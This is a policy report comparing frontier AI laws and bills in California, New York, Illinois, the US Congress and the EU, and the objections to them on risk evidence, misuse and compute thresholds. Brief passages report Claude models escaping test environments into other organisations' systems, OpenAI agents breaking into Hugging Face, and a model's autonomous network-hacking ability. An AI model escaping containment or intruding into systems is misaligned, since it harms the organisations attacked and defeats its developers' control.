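# Objections to regulating frontier AI developers, and how they compare across proposals

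## The laws and bills in dispute, and what they require

Frontier AI regulation applies to the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Most AI legislation deals with particular uses, such as fake nude images or surveillance pricing. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a legislative update from MultiState, counts only a handful of frontier bills a session among thousands of AI-related ones. Since 2023, a US president, several state legislatures, the European Union and members of both chambers of Congress have written rules for frontier developers. Each attempt has drawn objections, some that the rules were too heavy and some that they were too light.

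### Frontier models and their developers

The usual American definition of a frontier model is the one in California's frontier law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Engineers call this total the training compute and measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the further rounds of training by which a developer adapts a model. Critics dispute whether computing power is a good guide to danger, but a company can estimate the figure before training begins and so know in advance whether the law will apply.

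Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has started to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents to the state and publish a transparency report with each new model, stating the model's intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments in that report, and write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

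SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, mistakenly lists the amount of harm and the kinds of behavior as alternatives, which would make the law much broader than it is. Discrimination, job losses, privacy and copyright fall outside the definition.

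One reason to place duties on the developer, even though somebody else usually misuses the model, is that rules about customers would not cover every danger. Thieves can steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, before the model has any customers, and a developer can lose control of a model that it uses only inside the company. The developer also holds the test results and can retrain the model or withhold it. The California Legislature noted in its findings that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

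The other reason to regulate developers is that there are so few of them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and money to keep extending what models can do. A rule for developers therefore applies to far fewer businesses than a rule for users, which would reach every business with an AI subscription, and the developers are wealthy companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, recommended a federal bill on this ground in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describing its targets as "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". The bill would still leave states free to regulate how businesses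 and individuals use AI systems, through consumer protection, civil rights, criminal and privacy law.

### The proposals in order

**Executive Order 14110**, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but according to CSIS, most state bills still use its threshold as their reference point.

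**SB 1047**, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was California's first frontier AI bill and passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models above the same threshold that also cost more than $100 million in computing. Before training began, developers would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report on what a better law would contain.

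**The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice.** The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. Providers of the largest general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the EU's AI Office can add smaller models by name. The Act states these duties only broadly, so a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show compliance with the Act another way. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

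**SB 53.** Wiener introduced a narrower bill in 2025, and Newsom signed it on September 29. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the duties that applied before training and the compulsory audits, but kept the requirements for publication and incident reporting and the protections for whistleblowers. It has been in force since January 2026.

**The RAISE Act.** New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act began as a stricter bill, closer to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended to adopt most of SB 53's wording. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* identifies the main remaining differences: New York has a shorter deadline for incident reports, a register of large developers, higher fines for repeat violations and no whistleblower section. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

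Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 by an overwhelming margin. MultiState describes the three state laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, with the large exception that only Illinois requires large developers to undergo an independent third-party audit. Most of SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement follows in 2028.

**The Great American AI Act** is a 269-page discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before it is introduced as a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released it on June 4, 2026. Much of it concerns matters other than frontier AI, such as workforce training and AI literacy. Its provisions for frontier developers, as listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, cover transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and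 review by independent verification organizations. In return, the draft offered developers three years of preemption, during which federal law would displace state law. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the preemption clause could displace all three state frontier laws.

**The FRONTIER Act.** Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on July 23, 2026. Unlike the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets no expiry date for its preemption clause and sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.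 The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the preemption clause targets.

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. *US HB9925* (2026), an entry in LegiScan's legislative database, shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. A month later, one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was still pressing for a committee to amend and vote on it in September. According to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, he also wanted to add language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills did clear committee that summer, but none had reached the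 House floor by September 17. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

**The Senate draft.** *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, followed in October with a framework that gives the federal government a role in testing models. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) presents it as a set of principles for Congress, so it has no clauses to compare with the other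 proposals. Neither text has become law.

In December 2026, frontier developers are subject to two sets of binding rules, the EU's and California's. New York's and Illinois's rules take effect in January 2027.

### The duties compared

Leaving aside the two congressional drafts, the proposals line up as follows.

| Proposal and status | Published framework | Regular reports to government | Incident reports | Audits | Liability or power to stop a model | Largest penalty |
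|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | No | Training plans, weight security, test results | No | No | No | None in the order |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes, with redactions | Yearly compliance statement | 72 hours | Yearly, independent | Full-shutdown capability; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
| EU AI Act and Code (in force) | Sent to the AI Office; public summary where needed | Model report at release, then updates | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
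| SB 53 (in force) | Yes, large developers | Summary of internal-use risks every 3 months, large developers | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, large developers | As SB 53, plus an ownership filing every 2 years | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes, large developers | Close to SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Independent, from 2028 | No | Civil penalty, attorney general only |
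| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Yes, large developers | Summary of internal-use risks every 3 months, plus a yearly registration | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yearly for large developers; at least every 6 months for very large ones | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

Summaries of these laws conflict, often because the bills changed late. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum gave the RAISE Act's fines as $10 million and $30 million in an explainer written while the bill was awaiting Hochul's signature. The amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million, but the old figures still circulate. CSIS dates the start of SB 53 to January 2027, a year too late. It also treats SB 53 as applying only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but smaller companies still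 owe transparency reports and incident reports. They face little threat of a penalty if they don't comply, though, because the statute's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

For the three state laws, "no" under liability in the table means that the statute creates no new right for injured people to sue and gives no official the power to hold back a model. A developer's framework can still be binding. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, even if nobody is harmed.

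The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own framework. A very large developer would also need an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

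Under the bill's emergency power, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

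### Who objects

Objections to these proposals fall into two broad kinds. Some critics think a rule is too strict because it costs more than it is worth, requires something nobody can yet do, or falls on the wrong companies. They want the clause narrowed or removed. Others think a rule is too weak because it leaves out a danger, relies on developers' own claims, or replaces a stronger rule, and they want it strengthened. An amendment that satisfies one group will therefore often draw objections from the other.

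Large developers bear the duties directly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all argued over the wording of these rules, and some have changed sides from one bill to the next. Investors and startups joined the debate in large numbers over SB 1047, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator campaigned against the bill on behalf of young companies that build on frontier models or hope to train their own. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress lobby for technology companies as a group. Open-weight advocates include academics, software developers and companies that release models for anyone to download. They are particularly concerned about duties that depend on a developer still controlling a model after release.

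The federal executive is an unusual objector because it is itself a government. Under Trump, the White House has mostly opposed state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court. Another order, in June 2026, set up the White House's own voluntary arrangement for testing models before release.

Civil-society groups, including labor unions and consumer advocates, tend to worry about harms to workers and consumers that the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out, and about losing the state laws that address those harms. Safety advocates, the organizations and researchers most concerned with catastrophic risk, generally support duties on frontier developers and object when a bill weakens those duties.

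The Great American AI Act draft met resistance within days, both for requiring too much and for requiring too little. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies. On the day of release, a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates also objected, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. Even as a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, Subramanyam called it "not perfect" and "only the first step" in July, and said that Congress needed a bill that could actually pass.

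## The objection that the risks are unproven and that use, not development, should be regulated

Most objections to frontier AI rules concern a particular clause, and legislators can answer them by amending it. Two objections apply to any duty on developers, however narrow. The first is that catastrophic harm from AI is still speculative, so binding rules are premature. The second is that a model is a general-purpose tool, so the law should punish people who misuse it rather than regulate its development.

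Business groups made both arguments in August and September 2024, in letters urging Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, wrote jointly with seven other groups. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote for itself and 13 others, including TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main national business lobby, sent its own letter, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made more careful versions of both arguments in a series of essays.

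### The argument that binding rules are premature

NetChoice and its co-signatories called the harms that SB 1047 addressed "entirely theoretical", because nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. The damage to California's economy, they wrote, was "all too real". The California Chamber wrote of "threats that in no way appear to be imminent". The U.S. Chamber called the requirements "premature" and thought they would duplicate federal efforts, a complaint that lost much of its force five months later, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Step by step, the argument is:

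1. A binding rule imposes costs immediately, on developers and on the people who use their models.
2. A government can justify those costs only with evidence that the harm is likely enough to outweigh them.
3. Nobody has caused a catastrophe with an AI model, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely one is.
4. Binding rules against catastrophic harm are therefore premature.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the best defense of the claim about estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can base a probability on past cases, as a car insurer does, but there are no past cases of human extinction by AI. A forecaster can also use a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, and judgments differ enormously.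 In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median among expert forecasters was 0.38%. Track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that someone who never gave any event less than a 1% chance would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before the error reliably showed up under a common scoring rule. They concluded that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates.

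This is a good argument against using extinction forecasts to justify a law. But SB 53 and its successors don't depend on those forecasts. They define catastrophes that are far smaller than extinction, and some events of that size have happened before. Narayanan and Kapoor note elsewhere that computer worms have caused billions of dollars in damage.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that Newsom commissioned after his veto, gave the fullest reply. It took no position on any bill, but it argued that evidence of risk includes simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as observed harm. It gave the example that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. That example is weaker than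 it looks, because physicists could make the prediction from a well-tested theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor say AI forecasters have no such theory.

Their argument about the danger of waiting is stronger. It comes from the "evidence dilemma" described in an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if capabilities jump, a government that waited for proof may be too late to act. Companies may also hold the evidence. The tobacco industry suppressed independent research, which held back stronger state policies and led to years of expensive litigation. Bommasani and colleagues were careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

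They recommended rules that generate evidence, such as publication requirements, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful events. If nobody can estimate a risk, that is a reason not to ban something useful, but it is also a reason to make developers disclose their test results, which would provide much of the evidence needed to estimate it.

Evidence of the risks grew between the veto and the report's publication in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one study. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google published these warnings when no frontier AI law required them to, which shows both that voluntary disclosure can work and how much policymakers were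 relying on it.

### The argument that the law should punish misuse

For NetChoice and its co-signatories, the fundamental flaw of SB 1047 was that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". Their reasoning was roughly this:

1. A foundation model is a general-purpose tool, and the same output can serve good or bad ends.
2. Whether an output does harm depends on the user's purpose and situation, which the developer cannot see or control.
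3. The law can hold the person who does the harm responsible.
4. The law should therefore punish misuse and leave development alone.

The California Chamber compared SB 1047 to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car around their engine. That overstated the duty, since the bill required developers to take reasonable care, as NetChoice acknowledged in its letter. The Chamber gave a better example of a customer who retrains a model on weapons data that the original developer had left out.

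Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a developer can't prevent misuse through the model alone. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page, and the model is never shown the page, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would need to ask are likewise about ordinary biology. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses where attacks arrive, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

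However, they drew a much narrower conclusion than the trade groups. They applied the argument mainly to misuse and thought it applied less strongly to accidents. They wanted outside testers to find out what attackers could do with the newest models, because a developer has an incentive not to know. They also wanted anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it. A legislature could accept everything in the essay and still place several duties on developers.

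One reply to the trade groups is that only the developer can test a model before its release or let someone else do so. A hospital or software company cannot prepare for a capability it has never heard of. Another reply is that punishment comes too late for some harms. Imprisoning someone who released a pathogen does not stop it from spreading, and the threat of prison does little to deter a foreign government's hackers or an attacker who expects to die. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues only that some safeguards work best in the model and others where people use it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an opinion article in Fast Company Middle East, similarly argues for holding both model makers and the companies that build on their models accountable.

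The argument is weakest in cases where no one misuses the model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents, and OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A law regulating only customers' use would not have applied to these incidents, because the developers, not customers, were running the models.

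AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are also less like tools than chatbots are. In 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), dissented when the agency penalized Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He warned that penalizing the maker of a multipurpose tool for what others might do with it could discourage innovation. Ferguson now chairs the FTC, and Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that by October 2026 the agency's position was that companies are responsible under consumer protection law for what their AI agents do.

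Lawmakers can also regulate the company rather than its models or their uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to do this for large AI developers, modeled on American rules for financial firms and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. Rules for the company can cover its security and its internal use of models without requiring anyone to certify that a general-purpose tool is safe. SB 53 already partly takes this approach, since its heaviest duties depend on the developer's revenue as well as on the model.

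### The test from Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at hacking. Anthropic reported that within weeks the model had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system. It attributed this skill to the model's general ability to understand and modify complex software. The company limited access to a group of organizations in its Project Glasswing program so that they could find and fix flaws first.

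The British government's testers largely confirmed the advance. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test shows a danger to small and poorly protected systems but not how the model would fare against well-defended ones.

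*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and found that skeptics were partly right to think Anthropic was exaggerating. On about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of turning known flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly three to 13). The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organizations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that wide access to such capabilities would force software makers to patch much faster or face many more successful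 attacks.

None of this contradicts the NetChoice letter's claim, which was about mass casualties. The California Chamber's claims now look weaker. It said SB 1047 regulated "a technology that does not yet exist" against threats that were not imminent, but 19 months later a model could take over a weakly defended corporate network by itself. Serious cyberattacks were among the harms the bill covered. The evidence on biological weapons is still less direct.

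Mythos also gives the tool argument some support. The same skill is used to find flaws and to fix them, so a rule that kept it out of models would also have denied it to defenders. But the defenders got their head start because Anthropic tested the model before a general release and chose to hold it back. A law against misuse would have applied only after the first attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan responded to this new situation in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI may temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. But they oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, which restrict activity before any harm has occurred, burden people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal lawmaking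 process. In their view, restricting access to a dangerous capability gains a few months at most, because open-weight models soon catch up. To gain more time, they argue, a government would have to license releases and restrict open models. They would rather spend money on resilience to attacks, for example by testing hospitals' systems, paying people who report flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

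How much this objection counts against frontier regulation depends on the duty imposed. A law requiring developers to publish a safety framework does not block any release or bypass the democratic process, and Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency and auditing as areas where they agree with people who are more worried about AI. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model is much closer to what they fear, since the Commerce Secretary could use it before anyone had suffered harm. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have done little to build resilience so far, so resilience is a weak substitute for regulation in the short term.

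Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, takes a middle position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She considers the danger serious but thinks that trying to keep capabilities out of the wrong hands permanently is unrealistic and invites authoritarian control. She would instead make the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between when a capability first appears and when it has spread to everyone. A government has to know when that time starts in order to use it, which is an argument for making developers report what their newest models can do.

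### Voluntary commitments as the alternative

Some groups that opposed SB 1047 still favored some limits on developers. The California Chamber told Newsom that many of its members had supported the White House's voluntary commitments. Companies and governments have since tried several versions of voluntary commitments.

Twenty leading AI companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from an international summit in May 2024. According to CSIS, signatories promised to write a safety framework, assess their models' risks, reduce those risks and publish the framework, though they could redact it. Compliance has been uneven. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found that many companies had published frameworks with thresholds that would trigger safety measures, but that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency and remained opaque in key areas. The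 California Legislature reached a similar view in its findings for SB 53. Neither assessed the Seoul signatories individually. A company that breaks its Seoul promises risks its reputation, but the commitments carry no fine. SB 53 later introduced fines for breaking similar promises.

Alarm over Mythos led to the federal testing program. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow models with major security implications to be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order of June 2, 2026 was much weaker. CSIS describes it as a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to a model before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, also made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with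 Anthropic and OpenAI.

A company can decline to take part, or withdraw, without breaking any law. It may lose goodwill with the federal government, which has other powers over the company, including the export controls it applied to Anthropic's models ten days after the order. Outsiders would have trouble noticing a broken promise because the framework was still unpublished on September 9, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it.

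The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's preferred term for AI, is more specific. Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Microsoft, despite its testing agreement, is not among the six. Mascellino lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

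- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior, including whether it hacks other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord originally had no dates, but in December the companies (with xAI now listed as SpaceX) agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

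The accord creates no legal requirement or penalty, though on paper it is faster than legislation and in places stricter, since no state law requires an audit before 2028. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. A company that misses a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The FTC can pursue companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case over a false public claim to have met the commitments, but probably not over a missed deadline alone.

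The signatories disagree with some of the accord's admirers about whether it is enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". All six companies signed a text acknowledging that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

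## Who is covered: objections to thresholds of computing power, cost and revenue

The White House accord applies to six companies because their executives signed it. A law has to define which companies it covers, and most frontier AI laws do this with thresholds of computing power, cost or revenue. Critics say these thresholds miss dangerous models and will also catch harmless companies, and both complaints can be true of the same threshold.

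### The thresholds compared

| Law or bill | Which models count | Which companies count |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing; also versions of such models that cost over $10 million to fine-tune | Any developer of such a model |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing; also models distilled from these for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent in total on training frontier models; academic research at universities exempt |
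| SB 53, and RAISE as signed | Over 10^26 operations | Any developer of such a model; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (not passed) | Over $5 million spent on one model | Over $100 million spent on models in 12 months |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the AI Office; basic paperwork from 10^23 | Any provider of such a model |

Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, a large model had to meet both an operations threshold and a cost threshold, so the cost threshold narrowed coverage. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, wrongly describes New York's $100 million threshold as bringing in more models. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, say the New York bill had no operations threshold, but Gluck cites the clause that set one.

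Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. According to CSIS, New York's legislators probably added their distillation clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 that reportedly cost only $6 million. They removed the clause before the final text, perhaps because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful. Michigan's bill sets a low cost threshold for the model and a high one for the developer's total yearly spending, so it could cover a cheap model if the developer had spent heavily on the experiments that led to it.

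### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters.

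Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens uses 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 operations, which is nine times the EU threshold but just below the American threshold of 10^26. With 600 billion active parameters and the same number of tokens, the total is 1.08 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model under SB 53. The cutoff is about 556 billion parameters, and few people would expect a model just above it to be noticeably more dangerous than one just below.

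This first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, is called pretraining. SB 53 also counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so these stages can take a model over the threshold. The 500-billion-parameter model would cross it after another 10^25 operations, about 11% of what its pretraining used.

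Additions of that size can improve a model a great deal. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written jointly with staff of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, discusses o1, which OpenAI apparently made by training GPT-4o to reason at length. This training raised the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77%, and probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Adding 10% to the example model's compute would bring it to 9.9 × 10^25 operations, still under the threshold. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Adding a fifth would bring the example model to 1.08 × 10^26 operations.

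SB 53's definition does not mention the computing a developer uses on other models while building the one being measured. A distilled model learns from a larger "teacher" model, but Epoch AI points out that most rules count only the student's training. Its example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Rules also tend to leave out reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but Biden's executive order did not. None of the totals account for the tools a model can use after release, such as web search or a programming environment, although these can make it much more capable.

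### Size as a proxy for danger

Governor Newsom made the best-known objection to thresholds in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

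Supporters of the bill found it hard to take seriously Newsom's objection that it left out smaller models. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom was faulting the bill for leaving models out while vetoing the only rules on offer. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and covers only general-purpose models, so a specialized model is exempt however large it is. SB 53 imposes much lighter duties than SB 1047 did, which addresses Newsom's complaint about burdening harmless uses, but not his complaint that small or specialized models are not covered.

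The computer scientist Sara Hooker had made the technical case against compute thresholds a few months before the veto, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that thresholds like the existing ones were likely to fail because the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

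In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI defend a more modest use of thresholds. They argue that crossing one should prompt further scrutiny, such as model evaluations and risk assessments, and that the results should inform the choice of safeguards. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. SB 53 works roughly this way, since a large developer whose model exceeds the threshold must assess and report the model's risks but can choose its own safeguards.

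This is a good defense against the objection that thresholds cover too much, because the developer of a large model that turns out to be harmless loses only what it spent finding out. But nobody looks more closely at a model that the filter misses, so the defense is weak against the objection that thresholds cover too little.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one, as it appears to do with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 is one of the few models that outside analysts put above the threshold, and o3 is not on their list. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, says Anthropic scored GPT-4.5 at 137 and o3 at 149 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

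Even so, computing power has advantages as a legal test. It is known before training, and Epoch AI notes that an auditor can check it afterward and that it means the same thing at different companies. Epoch AI also expects the developers that spend most on computing to keep producing the most capable models.

### Which models and companies the 10^26 threshold reaches

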